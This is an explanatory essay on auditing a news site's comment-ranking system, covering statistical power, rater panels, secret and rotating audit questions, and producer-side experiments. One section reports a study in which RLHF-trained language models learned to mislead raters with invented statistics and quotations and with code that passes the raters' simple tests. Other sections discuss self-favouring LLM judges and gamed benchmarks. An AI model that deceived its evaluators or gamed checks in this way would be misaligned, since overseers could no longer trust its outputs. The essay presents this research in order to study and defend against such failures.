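The formula also treats the ratings as if they were the quality itself. To detect a gain of 0.2 standard deviations in the underlying quality, the auditor has to divide n by the reliability. With r = 0.36 and one comment per person, that gives:

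| Raters per comment | Reliability of their average | Comments per month | Ratings per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 1,089 | 1,089 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 625 | 1,875 |
| 7 | 0.80 | 492 | 3,444 |

The most efficient way to compare two months is to rate many comments, with few raters for each. But with only one rater per comment, the auditor can't estimate how reliable the ratings are or find out whether supporters and opponents of the closure see the same comment differently. Three raters per comment is a reasonable compromise.

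### Testing the panel with known cases

If the panel finds no difference between the months, either there is none or the panel can't detect it. The auditor can find out which by mixing in comments of known quality. An editor takes 60 January comments and writes three new versions of each: one that adds another reason and a real source, one that adds courtesy phrases, and one that adds an invented source. No rater sees more than one version of the same comment.

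Tripathi and colleagues built their test in a similar way. Their software could check whether an answer followed its formatting instructions, so they knew which answers were equally good. They then paired confident answers that broke the instructions with plain answers that followed them. The news site could pair a gracious comment that gives no reasons with a blunt one that gives three. The test has to include real improvements as well as tricks, because a panel that gave every comment the same score would pass a test made up only of tricks.

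The results also help interpret the main comparison. Suppose the panel gives 10 extra points for a real reason and 2 for courtesy phrases. If all 400 commenters who changed had added only courtesies, the panel's average would rise by 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 points. If they had all added real reasons, it would rise by 4. A rise of 2.4 would suggest an even split, but with 392 comments a month the margin of error is about 2.8 points either way, so that result would also be compatible with everyone adding only courtesies or everyone adding real reasons. The auditor would need a larger sample to estimate the split.

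If the panel rewards the invented source as much as the real one, the auditor should change the panel or its tools before asking about June. A panel that passes the test may still be fooled by the commenters, because they have had months to find out what works, while the editor invented the test's tricks in an afternoon.

### How wrong answers get past careful raters

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports a well-known experiment on this problem. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect people's ratings of a language model's outputs, train a second model to predict those ratings, and then train the first model to raise the predicted rating. Here, the language model is the producer and the predicted rating is the ranking score.

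In one task, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (very roughly 3,700 words), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a Python program to solve a problem. Wen and colleagues knew which outputs were correct because people without a time limit had settled the answers and written an average of 34 tests for each program. The models were small, with about 7 billion parameters, and are now long out of date.

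For the questions, they tried two scores. One imitated people's judgements of arguments on this task, and the other imitated general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two AI answers. For the programs, they scored whether each one passed the two simplest tests, which resembled how their raters checked code.

The raters worked under most of the safeguards described above. Wen and colleagues hired 45 people for the questions and kept 35 after a training round, dropping those who did badly or simply agreed with the model. For the programs, they kept 10 of 20 students. For 250 questions or problems per task, the raters judged the model's outputs from before and after its training without knowing which were which. No rater saw the same question twice, and raters earned more for correct judgements. They had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program,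 and could run their own tests on the programs.

After training, the raters approved more outputs, but the share of correct outputs barely rose. The false positive rate below is the share of wrong outputs that raters accepted as correct.

| Task and score | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific score | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
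| Questions, general score | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The model's outputs had changed, while the raters put in no less effort than before. They used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. Both versions of the model invented evidence, but the untrained model's evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, while the trained model produced plausible statistics and quotations and no longer contradicted itself halfway through. Its wrong programs were harder to read and tended to pass the few simple tests that raters wrote. One program passed all of a rater's tests but only 26.8% of the full set.

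When Wen and colleagues trained the model on true correctness instead, it got more answers right, and its wrong answers misled raters much less often.

Later criticism has weakened the paper's broader claim that ordinary training produces this behaviour. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the code had cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the questions couldn't be answered from what remained. The model that predicted the ratings didn't see the passage, so it couldn't check the answers against it. Since the producer mostly couldn't find the right answer either, persuasion was the main thing left to learn. They reran the version with the general score, using a newer producer model that reasoned before answering and giving the full text to both the producer and the rating model. Accuracy rose from 49%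 to 72%. When they restored the cuts but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the score rose, so the cuts can't explain the original pattern by themselves.

The forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply by Wen's team. They argued that such cuts are common in popular training software and that people with limited time can't check long articles either.

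Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human-rater part, and they changed only one of the three set-ups. They also found shortened texts in the programming task, though fewer of them. So we should doubt that standard training makes models this misleading, but we still have evidence that these raters accepted more wrong outputs after the models' training, which is mainly what an auditor needs to know. A commenter with no time to look up delivery figures can also fairly be described as a producer who can't easily be right but can easily sound right.

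### Time, tools and ground truth

The raters had three minutes for a passage of 3,700 words, which takes about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary speed of 250 words a minute. They couldn't use the evidence in front of them, so they had to judge the argument by how it sounded.

Blinding doesn't help with this, because it removes the raters' prejudices about the source but not their susceptibility to the text. To see how much it can matter, suppose that 60% of the factual claims in comments are true in both January and June. Raters accept 90% of the true claims in both months. They accept 30% of the false ones in January and 48% in June, roughly the rates for programs in Wen and colleagues' experiment. Then the share of claims they accept is

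January: 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 66%,

June: 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.48 = 73%.

The audit would report a gain of 7 points in accuracy although nothing had become more accurate.

The news site should therefore give raters a search engine, the council's published papers and as much time as they need. It also needs ground truth, meaning answers that don't depend on anybody's impression. A reporter could take 100 factual claims at random from each month and settle them by phoning the council. The auditor can then work out the panel's monthly false positive rate. If it has gone up, commenters have become better at misleading the panel, and part of the improvement in the panel's ratings is false.

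Checking a claim directly, such as by phone, only works if somebody can settle it. The auditor can't check that way whether a comment is respectful, and has to rely more on the panel's variety to judge it.

### Language models as a cheaper panel

Human panels are expensive. Wen and colleagues paid $1.50 to $3 for each judgement of an answer, so 5,000 judgements would have cost at least $7,500. Rao and Callison-Burch collected 5,003 judgements from each of three language models that were current in autumn 2026, on texts such as essays, chemistry answers and chatbot replies, and paid between about $2 and $20 per model. At that price a news site can rate every comment, look at small groups of commenters separately, and rate everything again when it thinks of a better question. If it keeps the same version of the model and the same instructions, the standard won't change.

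The verdicts aren't always good. On essays by people learning English, the three models exactly matched the human label between 14% and 30% of the time, while an individual human rater matched the other raters 51% of the time.

Language models also have known biases as judges. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) recounts early studies which found that they were swayed by the order of the answers and favoured long answers and their own. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, judges ranked answers from their own model family 1.27 places higher than judges from other families ranked the same answers. Seven of the eight judges still favoured their own answers when they were asked only to rank by overall quality, with no list of criteria. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges favoured their own families but Llama and Mistral judges did not. A family's answers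 may also be better, so *Beyond the Surface* (2025) measures favouritism as the gap between a judge's score for its own answers and a trusted outside judgement of the same answers.

This matters even when all the commenters are human. By June, more of them may ask a chatbot to polish their comments. A judge from the same model family as the chatbot could then rate the June comments higher for their style.

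The auditor should choose a judge from a different family than the ranking model and, as far as anyone can tell, than the tools commenters use. That removes one source of shared error, but others remain. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. On one leaderboard with 71 models, when both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies.

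Asking many models doesn't solve this. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. The number of independent votes they were worth is

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2,

which is the same correction as for several comments by one person. The three most similar pairs were all from different families. When all nine models agreed they were still wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. By the same measure, ten people were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes. Some of Kohli's models date from 2024, but Rao and Callison-Burch found much the same with newer ones. They took the most confident mistakes of Jev, a different kind of model that returns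 only probabilities, and found that the language models repeated 96% of them. Independent errors would have given about 50%.

The problem is worst for the qualities a comment ranking is likely to measure. On the two subjective criteria in Mukherjee and colleagues' data, five language models agreed with one another about as much as people did, but their agreement with people was only 58% and 66% of the agreement among people. On the criterion with checkable requirements, it was 88%. A language model is therefore better suited to counting the reasons in a comment than to judging how respectful it is.

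Kim and colleagues advise calibrating each judge against true answers. The news site can do this by having people rate a random part of each month's sample:

corrected average = judge's average for all comments + average of (human rating − judge's rating) in the part that people rated.

Suppose the judge's average rises from 50 in January to 57 in June. In the sample that people also rated, they scored the January comments 2 points lower than the judge did and the June comments 8 points lower. The corrected averages are 48 and 49, so 6 of the 7 points were the judge's error. Each month needs its own correction, because applying January's correction to June would have left the 7-point rise unchanged.

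Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that corrections of this kind can't reduce the number of true answers needed by more than half when the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates.

### CHASE

The CHASE simulation shows what a cheap panel can reveal when producers adapt for a long time. Gao and colleagues published it in August 2026. They took web documents in six subject areas, with 20 queries per area and 5 to 10 documents per query, and ran a loop of four stages:

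1. Rank. A Gemini model orders the documents for each query, five times in shuffled order, and the simulation averages the ranks.
2. Discriminate. A statistical model compares the top 10% of documents with the rest on 25 features, such as word count, headings and citations, and picks the five that best predict success.
3. Rewrite. A GPT model edits about 29% of the losing documents to bring those five features closer to the winners' average. Its instructions forbid it to invent facts.
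4. Evaluate. Every five rounds, a Claude model scores each document from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and usefulness.

The loop ran for 20 rounds, with five repetitions. The main measure was the correlation between a document's closeness to the winners' style and the Claude judge's rating of its quality.

| Subject area | Correlation, first → last round | Average quality, first → last round |
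|---|---|---|
| Retail | 0.110 → 0.063 | 3.51 → 3.62 |
| Video games | 0.129 → 0.062 | 2.27 → 2.23 |
| Books | 0.022 → 0.004 | 3.02 → 2.84 |
| Web | 0.202 → 0.095 | 2.91 → 2.83 |
| News | 0.164 → 0.060 | 2.20 → 2.19 |
| Debate | 0.104 → 0.039 | 3.03 → 3.03 |

The correlation fell by 0.068 on average, but quality changed by less than a tenth of a point in four of the six areas. Quality rose in retail and fell noticeably only in books.

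Gao and colleagues ran two controls. The first ranked the documents without rewriting them, so their similarity to one another necessarily stayed exactly the same. The second kept the rewriting but picked the target features at random. The correlation then changed by +0.001 in retail, +0.014 in debate and −0.036 in news, compared with −0.047, −0.065 and −0.104 in the main experiment. This suggests that chasing the winners, rather than rewriting itself, lowered the correlation. The debate comparison is weak, though, because the correlation began at 0.009 in the control and at 0.104 in the main experiment.

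The simulation doesn't show how much real producers would improve. Its rewriter wasn't allowed to find new facts, which rules out the best kind of real gain, or to invent them, which rules out most of the worst mimicry. A separate model still detected fabrication in 3.4% of the rewrites it checked. The quality judge was also a language model. Its scores had a correlation of 0.58 with the ratings three people gave 60 of the documents. That is respectable, but the judge and the ranker could still share blind spots.

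This result gives the news site a reason to check the classifier as well as the comments. The auditor can compare the top three with the random samples, and also correlate the classifier's scores with the panel's ratings each month. Detecting a drop in this correlation as small as the average one in CHASE would take about 3,400 comments a month, more than most sites could pay people to read. A language-model judge could rate them all for a few dollars, with people rating part of each month's sample to correct the judge's ratings.

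## Keeping audit criteria undisclosed and changing them over time

Commenters who knew the panel's questions could write for the panel, just as they already write for the classifier. Keeping the questions secret helps prevent this, but secrecy has drawbacks and becomes less effective as people infer the questions from what the site publishes and changes. The auditor therefore also has to replace questions from time to time, while keeping June's results comparable with January's.

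### What a secret rule does to effort

The idea of keeping criteria undisclosed comes from exams. In 1830 Jeremy Bentham argued that candidates for the civil service should not know which part of the syllabus their test would cover, so that they would have to study all of it. In 2004 Bevan and Hood recommended more randomness in assessing English health service organisations, which were gaming a published list of indicators. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) cites both and adds the case of American law schools, which a magazine ranks using published weights. Some schools cut their full-time intake to raise their median entrance score, and some created make-work jobs for their own graduates.

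Their model shows when secrecy helps. Suppose a ranking can reward two things, giving reasons and checking facts, and readers need a balance of both. Some commenters find giving reasons easier and others find checking facts easier, but only the commenters know which is easier for them.

If the rule is public and both tasks count equally, each commenter puts all their effort into the task they find easier. Raising the weight on checking to attract those who prefer giving reasons would strengthen the others' incentive to only check. Ederer and colleagues prove that no public rule with a fixed reward per unit of each task can get both kinds of commenter to do some of both. Letting commenters choose from a menu of such rules doesn't help either.

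In this design, the site commits, before anyone writes, to tossing a coin to choose between a rule that favours reasons and a rule that favours checking. Commenters know both rules but not which one will apply. Anyone who neglects checking risks a very poor result, so a commenter who dislikes risk will do some checking as insurance.

A simplified example gives an idea of the size of the effect. Let a be a commenter's effort on reasons and b their effort on checking, which they find 1.25 times as costly. The total cost to them is ½(a + 1.25b)². The coin decides whether they earn 9a or 9b, and there are no chance errors in measurement. Let r be their aversion to risk, defined so that an extra point is worth e^(rx) times as much in an outcome that pays x points less. At the best split, the insurance value of checking exactly offsets its higher cost:

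e^(9r(a − b)) = 1.25, so a − b = ln(1.25) / 9r.

If the commenter does some of both tasks, setting marginal reward equal to marginal cost also gives a + 1.25b = 9/2.25 = 4. The table compares this with a public rule that gives a reward of 4.5 for each unit of either task.

| Rule | Commenter | Effort on reasons | Effort on checking | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Any aversion to risk | 4.50 | 0 | 20 for certain |
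| Coin toss | Dislikes risk (r = 0.05) | 2.05 | 1.56 | 18 or 14 |
| Coin toss | Hardly minds risk (r = 0.005) | 4.09 | 0 | 37 or 0 |

The coin toss gets the cautious commenter to check facts, but total effort falls from 4.50 to 3.61 and the commenter bears a risk that the public rule didn't impose. Ederer and colleagues show that for any scheme with a coin toss, some public scheme produces the same total effort with less risk. An employer would have to pay higher wages to make up for the risk. A news site doesn't pay its commenters, so it would probably lose some of them.

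A public rule is therefore better if commenters hardly mind risk, as in the bottom row, or if readers don't much need a balance of the two tasks. It is also better if commenters don't privately know which task they find easier, because the site can then set the weights to suit them. According to Ederer and colleagues, secrecy is more likely to be better when people only weakly prefer one task, when they strongly dislike risk, when the two tasks are worth much more together than apart, and when errors in measuring the tasks are small or highly correlated. Errors matter because a rule that counts both tasks averages out independent errors, unlike a rule that relies on one task. In some limiting cases, the coin toss works almost as well as if the site knew every commenter's type.

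These conditions don't fit online comments very well. If the site redraws its rule every day, the luck evens out for someone who posts daily, and they can go back to the easy task. Each draw would have to last for weeks to worry anybody, but people would then have weeks to discover the rule by seeing which comments reach the top. An operator with a thousand automated accounts has even less to fear from a bad draw on any one of them.

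### When to announce what counts

Edward Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, found a different cost of secrecy, which arises even if nobody minds risk. He compared a teacher deciding whether to announce what a test will cover with police deciding whether to announce where they will look for speeders. The right choice depends on how hard it is for people to comply.

Suppose a comment could have ten good qualities, the ranking rewards two of them, and each rewarded quality is worth 50 points to the commenter. If the site keeps the two secret, adding any one quality has an expected reward of 50 × 2/10 = 10 points. Commenters will add all ten if the effort of adding each one is as bad to them as losing 8 points. If it is as bad as losing 20, they will add none, although they would have added the two rewarded ones if the site had named them. If it is worse than losing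 50, they won't add any in either case.

Keeping the criteria secret therefore works best with people who find good writing easy, and it can discourage everyone else. If most of a site's commenters are struggling, the site would do better to tell them the two criteria that matter most.

### A hidden audit carries no reward

In both models, the hidden rule determines people's rewards. The panel's questions don't affect anyone's reward, so keeping them secret neither imposes risk on commenters nor pushes them towards balanced effort. The only purpose of the secrecy is to keep the measurement valid. The questions are also easier to keep secret than the ranking's criteria, because commenters get feedback from the ranking on every post but none from the audit.

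The site can therefore publish much about its ranking rule while keeping its audit questions secret. But if it demotes individual commenters who score poorly with the panel, the audit becomes a second ranking rule, with all the drawbacks described above.

Hiding the questions achieves little if the people being judged control the answers. *Myths of official measurement* compares official school test results with an independent test that put the same questions to the same students. Reported achievement was twice as high in the official data, and the content of the questions can't explain the difference. Within schools, the gap was smaller in grades that had several versions of the test booklet and outside graders. At the news site, the team responsible for the ranking therefore shouldn't run the panel or score its answers.

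Koretz and Béguin give a political reason for the same arrangement. Everyone in a school system benefits from rising scores, and an audit can only confirm or reduce the reported gains, so they expect that auditing will require either a change of policy or an independent body with no stake in the scores.

### Five ways to rotate audit questions

The researchers who proposed audit questions for school tests also worked out how to schedule them. A state test usually contains ordinary questions that change every year and linking questions that repeat from one year to the next, so that statisticians can put both years' scores on one scale. Koretz and Béguin add audit questions, in one of five ways:

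| Design | Surprise | Comparability |
|---|---|---|
| The same audit questions every year from the start | Low after the first year | High, since all questions go on one scale before coaching begins |
| Several blocks, all tried out in the first year and then used in turn | Higher | High |
| New questions added later, aimed at known coaching | Highest | Low, since nobody answered them before coaching began |
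| A fixed set from the start and another set later | Low for the fixed set, high for the later one | Good, as long as coaching hasn't affected the fixed set |
| New questions that students elsewhere also answer | High | Depends on how similar those students are |

Besides being predictable, a fixed set of audit questions may miss the coaching that later occurs, because nobody knows in the first year which patterns teachers will exploit. Inflated scores would then look sound. Koretz and Béguin think a fixed set is most useful when a test's authors already know what they will leave out. They also suggest giving the audit questions to only a sample of students in the first year, so that the questions are still new to most students in the second.

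Alternating blocks gives producers less time to study any one block. This works only if the blocks differ in their incidental features, since otherwise practice on one will help with the next.

An auditor who adds questions in, say, the third year can read test-preparation books first and aim the new questions at what teachers are actually doing. But if students do worse on the new questions than on the old ones, the new questions may simply be harder. Koretz and Béguin's solution is to compare this gap between groups, assuming it should be larger in schools that do more coaching. An earlier study of Kentucky compared new and reused questions in this way. In three of four mathematics comparisons, schools with large gains found the new questions modestly harder relative to the reused ones. There was no such pattern in reading.

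Students in a place where the test has no consequences can supply the missing baseline. They answer both the linking and the audit questions, which shows how much harder the audit questions are for uncoached students. But schools there have little reason to cooperate and may teach a different curriculum, and their students may not try. Koretz and Béguin mention a high-school trial in which most students left the difficult written questions blank.

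Koretz and Béguin consider it impractical to make the whole test unpredictable, because that would require writing an enormous number of questions and make scores hard to compare from year to year.

The news site still has its January comments, whereas a school cannot go back and ask its 2009 students a question written in 2011. The auditor can write a question in June, aim it at the tricks commenters have learnt by then, and apply it to the January and June comments in one mixed batch. The commenters could not have seen the question in advance, and the January results provide a proper baseline. This method fails only where the old evidence has gone, for example if a comment linked to a page that no longer exists.

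### Linking two question sets

After a few years, rerating all the old comments with every new set of questions becomes expensive. The auditor can instead link the sets through questions they share.

Suppose the panel rated January's comments with set A and June's with set B, and that three questions appear in both. All scores are out of 100:

| | Average on the whole set | Average on the shared questions |
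|---|---|---|
| January, set A | 50 | 46 |
| June, set B | 58 | 50 |

The raw scores rose by 8 points, but set B may be more lenient. Set A's average is 4 points above the shared questions, and set B's is 8 points above them, so B appears to be 4 points more lenient than A. Subtracting those 4 points puts June at 54 on A's scale, so the estimated gain is 4 points, the same as the rise on the shared questions, from 46 to 50. With this method, the questions that aren't shared don't affect the estimated gain.

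The comparison therefore depends on the shared questions, which commenters have had the longest to learn. Suppose scores rose by 1 point on two of them and by 10 on the third, which asks whether a comment names a source. The average rise is 4 points, but most of it comes from the third question, and commenters may have learned that naming sources raises their scores. Koretz and Béguin warn of this problem in schools, where coaching makes the shared questions look easier than they are and so builds the inflation into the new scale.

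The auditor can check by rerating a random sample of the January comments with set B. If they average 57, the gain on set B is only 1 point, which matches the gain on the two shared questions that hadn't leaked. Rerating about 100 comments takes little work and is enough for a rough check whenever the questions change, but the auditor would need several hundred to measure a 3-point gap with any precision.

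### The New York pilots

Koretz and colleagues tested embedded audit questions using mathematics tests in New York State for grades 4, 7 and 8. They already knew that the state's scores were inflated and wanted to find out whether audit questions could detect the inflation.

They ran three studies. In one, they placed six audit questions on each form of a field test, a trial of new questions that didn't count towards students' results. In another, they placed up to four on each form of the real test. The third used questions the state itself had added to the real test, covering standards it had never tested before.

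Because nobody had answered the audit questions before coaching began, the gap between students' scores on ordinary and audit questions couldn't show the amount of inflation. Koretz and colleagues instead looked at which students had the largest gap. Schools benefit most from raising the scores of students just below the pass mark, so teachers have the most reason to coach them. In the pilots, this group was students who had scored up to three points below the mark the year before. If the audit questions worked, these students should do especially badly on them relative to the ordinary questions.

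| Grade | Forms tried | Forms reliable enough to use | Students just below the pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 7 | Larger gap on all seven |
| 7 | 8 | 2 | Larger gap on both |
| 8 | 9 | 4 | Larger gap on one, none on another, no clear pattern on two |

The fourth-grade result is strong because all seven gaps were statistically significant, six of them with p-values below 0.001. Gaps also tended to be larger for poor students and Black and Hispanic students, but those differences were smaller and less consistent.

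Twelve of the 25 forms were too unreliable to interpret. The main cause was the number of audit questions rather than the number of students, and subtracting one score from another made it worse. If two scores have equal variances, reliabilities R₁ and R₂ and a correlation of c, then the reliability of their difference is

(½(R₁ + R₂) − c) / (1 − c).

With reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.6, this gives (0.7 − 0.6)/0.4 = 0.25. The news site would face the same problem if it calculated an audit gap for each commenter from four questions. Averaging the gap over hundreds of commenters is much safer.

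Some audit questions also failed to work as audits. On most seventh-grade forms, ordinary and audit questions hardly differed in difficulty. Koretz and colleagues had deliberately kept the two similar so that they wouldn't mistake a harder question for evidence of coaching, and they suspect they sometimes made them too similar. In the eighth-grade part of the third study, the state seems to have made its ordinary questions less predictable, leaving little for the audit questions to detect. If an audit finds no difference, therefore, the scores may be sound, the audit may be weak, or the original measure may have improved.

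### How an audit leaks

If the panel finds that many commenters cite surveys that don't exist, and the site announces this, commenters learn that somebody looks up their sources. Some will become more honest, but others will cite real surveys that have nothing to do with their argument. The same thing happens without an announcement if the site retrains its classifier on the finding.

A leak does little harm if it tells producers only that accuracy matters, because the easiest way to do well on a good test of accuracy is to be accurate. Revealing that raters look up the first source in each comment is far more damaging, because producers then need to get only that source right.

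The site's own staff can also make an audit less reliable without knowing any of its questions, by trying many things and keeping whatever scores best. Singh, Nan and colleagues reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that Meta had tested 27 private versions of its models on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4. Chatbot Arena's operators disputed parts of the paper's analysis. If 27 versions are equally good, chance alone will put the best score about 2 standard errors above the average. Suppose the news site tried 27 versions of its ranking and had the panel rate 392 comments from each, with a standard deviation of 20 points. One standard error would be 20/√392, or about 1 point, so the winner would look about 2 points better than it was. That is half of what the site would gain if 400 in every 1,000 commenters each added a real reason.

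Dwork, Feldman, Hardt and colleagues (2015) offered a partial remedy in *The reusable holdout*. A holdout is data that an analyst sets aside to test conclusions drawn from the rest. The first test is fair, but if the analyst uses each result to decide what to try next, the conclusions gradually come to fit chance patterns in the holdout. In one demonstration, the labels were random, so nobody could have predicted new ones with more than 50% accuracy, but an analyst who kept consulting the holdout reached about 63% on it.

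Their procedure limits what each answer reveals. It compares the result on the analyst's own data with that on the holdout. If the two are close, it only confirms the analyst's figure. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the holdout's figure with random noise added and deducts one from a budget. When the budget runs out, the analyst needs a new holdout. The number of corrections the holdout can safely give grows roughly with the square of its size.

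A news site could apply the idea without the full mathematics. Its managers might say that a new ranking raised quality by 6 points. If the panel's figure is within 2 points of that, the auditor replies only that the panel agrees. If the panel found a gain of 1 point, the auditor reports an approximate figure and uses one of, say, five corrections allowed for the year.

This protects the sample of comments but not the questions. The theory assumes that the data stay the same while the analyst learns about them. But commenters who have learnt what the panel asks will write new comments to suit it, so a fresh sample doesn't help and the auditor needs new questions.

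### Private and refreshed AI benchmarks

AI developers have had the same trouble with benchmarks, the sets of test questions they use to compare models. Once the questions are public, they can end up in the text that models learn from, and developers can use the scores to choose between versions of a model.

One response is to use questions too new to be in the models' training data. *MathArena* (Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tests models on mathematics competitions soon after the organisers release the problems. A lower score on a newer competition could mean that it was harder, so the project compared the models with each year's human contestants, who served the same purpose as Koretz and Béguin's outside group. Relative to the humans, most models did better on the 2024 AIME, an American school competition, than on the 2025 AIME, which suggests that their training data included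 some of the 2024 problems.

Another response is to keep some questions private. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) has a public set of programming tasks and another set drawn from companies' private code. GPT-5 solved about 23% of the public tasks and about 15% of the private ones. This gap is harder to interpret, because the model may have benefited from having seen the public code, or the companies' code may be more difficult. No group of uncoached programmers had attempted both sets for comparison.

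Owners or users eventually abandon some benchmarks, too. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a public set of 500 programming tasks. It had found that leading models could reproduce some of the original solutions from memory, and that many of the tasks they still failed had faulty tests. Further gains on the benchmark were no longer good evidence of better programming ability. The models may well have still been improving, so a leaked benchmark is no evidence that they made no real gains.

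### When to retire a question

It is better to settle in advance when a question has to go, since managers will be reluctant to drop one that shows a large gain. A workable rule for the news site would be to retire a question as soon as any of these happens:

- the site uses its results to change the ranking, or publishes enough for commenters to guess it;
- its gain exceeds the gain on a fresh question about the same quality by more than twice the standard error of the difference;
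- it has been in use for a year.

To compare gains, the panel answers both questions about the comments from each month. Suppose the average on an old question about sources rises from 40 in January to 52 in June, while the average on a fresh one rises from 55 to 58. The fresh question is more lenient, but this doesn't affect the comparison, which uses only the changes. The old question's gain is 12 − 3 = 9 points larger. If the standard error is 2.5, the limit is 5, so the old question is dropped.

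The fresh question has to cover the same material in a different form. If it asked about insults instead of sources, the two gains could differ even without a leak. The time limit is there because the comparison will miss small leaks. With a standard error of 2.5, it would usually miss a leak that added 3 points.

If a retired question is hard to fake, the site can add it to the ranking, where commenters are supposed to adapt to it. The auditor should also recheck earlier results that relied on the retired question by applying the new question to the saved comments.

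### Is it fair to judge people by standards they can't see?

Someone whose comment ends up at the bottom of the page can reasonably ask why, and can't improve without an answer. Secrecy also favours people with the time and skill to work out the rules. In Lazear's model, secrecy may discourage the people who most need guidance.

Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms, other than small ones, to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language, including the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. A large social network couldn't easily comply while secretly choosing between two ranking rules by coin toss. The commenters' complaint would be just as reasonable if the news site in the example were exempt, which it might be, because the act's preamble gives a newspaper's comment section as an example of a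 minor feature that may not count as an online platform.

The EU's 2019 regulation on platforms and their business users required platforms to disclose the main parameters of their rankings, but it did not require them to reveal algorithms or information that would, with reasonable certainty, let people manipulate search results in ways that harm consumers.

Most of the objection concerns the ranking rather than the audit. The site can publish what it means by a constructive comment, an outline of how the ranking works, and that a panel checks the results, without disclosing the panel's questions. Schools similarly publish a syllabus but not the exam paper. Commenters then know what to aim for and lack only the information they would need to tailor their comments to the audit.

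This answer holds only if the secret questions stay within the published definition. If a panel marked comments down for slang when the site had never mentioned slang, it would be applying a hidden standard, and nobody outside could tell. The site should let an independent reviewer see the live questions in confidence, and publish each retired question with its results so that commenters can check whether it fit the published definition.

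## Randomising producers to see what the ranking makes them produce

Suppose the auditor has separated better writing from better picking, and the panel finds that people wrote better comments in June than in January. The site still can't conclude that its ranking caused the improvement. A chatbot that finds sources might have become popular in April, or the council might have started to publish its traffic data. If the news site's comments improved by 3 points, and those on a similar site with no quality ranking improved by 2 over the same months, the ranking probably accounts for only about 1 point.

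The site therefore needs to know what its commenters would have written in the same months under the old ranking. An ordinary A/B test on readers can't show this, because every comment appears on both versions of the page, so every commenter gets part of their audience from each ranking. The test shows which ranking works better for readers, but not what people would write if the new ranking were the only one.

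Such a test can show whether reading different posts changes what people write. Northwestern University (2026) described an experiment with alternative feeds on Bluesky, where an engagement-based feed did not significantly change what participants posted, liked or shared. But the experiment changed what participants saw, not how many people saw their posts, so it gave them no new reward to respond to.

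A producer-side experiment assigns the commenters themselves to different ranking rules at random. The difficulty is that their comments have to share a page.

### How one commenter's rule affects another

The simplest design scores half the commenters with the new rule and half with the old one, then sorts all the comments by score. Suppose the new rule adds 10 points to any comment that cites a source. Commenters who cite sources and get the bonus will overtake those who cite sources without getting it. They would gain less if the new rule applied to everyone, because the others who cite sources would get the bonus too. The test therefore exaggerates how much attention the new rule will bring them, and so how strong an incentive it creates. *Estimating Treatment Effects under Algorithmic Interference* (2024) shows that a simple comparison of creators under two rules can be severely biased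 for this reason.

The comparison assumes that what happens to a commenter depends only on their own rule, not on the rules other people are under. Statisticians call this no-interference assumption the stable unit treatment value assumption. If it holds, someone under the new rule is in the same position as they would be on a site that had adopted it for everybody.

### Putting two rankings on one page

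*Producer-Side Experiments Based on Counterfactual Interleaving Designs for Online Recommender Systems* (Wang and Ba, 2023) compares several designs using eight items, d1 to d8. Each item can be thought of as a comment by a different person. The old rule applies to the odd-numbered comments and orders them d3, d1, d5, d7, while the new rule applies to the even-numbered ones and orders them d4, d2, d8, d6.

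Double randomisation divides the readers as well. Half of them see only d3, d1, d5, d7, and the other half see only d4, d2, d8, d6. No page combines the two ranking rules, but each reader sees only half of the comments, and each commenter reaches only half of the readers. Wang and Ba think this differs too much from the real site to support valid conclusions.

Random spot labelling keeps everyone's comments on one page. The site randomly labels each position "old" or "new" and fills it with the next comment from that group. If the labels alternate, the comments appear in the order d3, d4, d1, d2, d5, d8, d7, d6.

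The flaw is easiest to see when the two rules are identical. Suppose both would sort all eight comments as d3, d1, d5, d7, d4, d2, d8, d6. The page should show that order, but with alternating labels it again shows d3, d4, d1, d2, d5, d8, d7, d6. If readers see only the top three comments, d4 has taken d5's place even though the ranking has not changed.

Counterfactual interleaving, which a team at Facebook Marketplace proposed in 2020, avoids this. The site ranks all the comments twice, once under each rule. Each comment by someone in the experiment takes its position from the ranking under that person's assigned rule, and the other comments fill the gaps. If the rules are identical, the page doesn't change.

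The rules sometimes assign two comments to the same position. If each group contains 1% of commenters, this happens at about one in 10,000 (0.01 × 0.01) of the positions where the rules disagree, and the site can choose between the two comments at random. If each group contains half the commenters, it happens at a quarter of those positions.

Small groups therefore solve the problem only on very large sites. With three raters per comment, the panel needed about 625 comments from each month, each by a different person, to detect a gain of 4 points. A site would need 62,500 commenters for 1% of them to make up 625 people.

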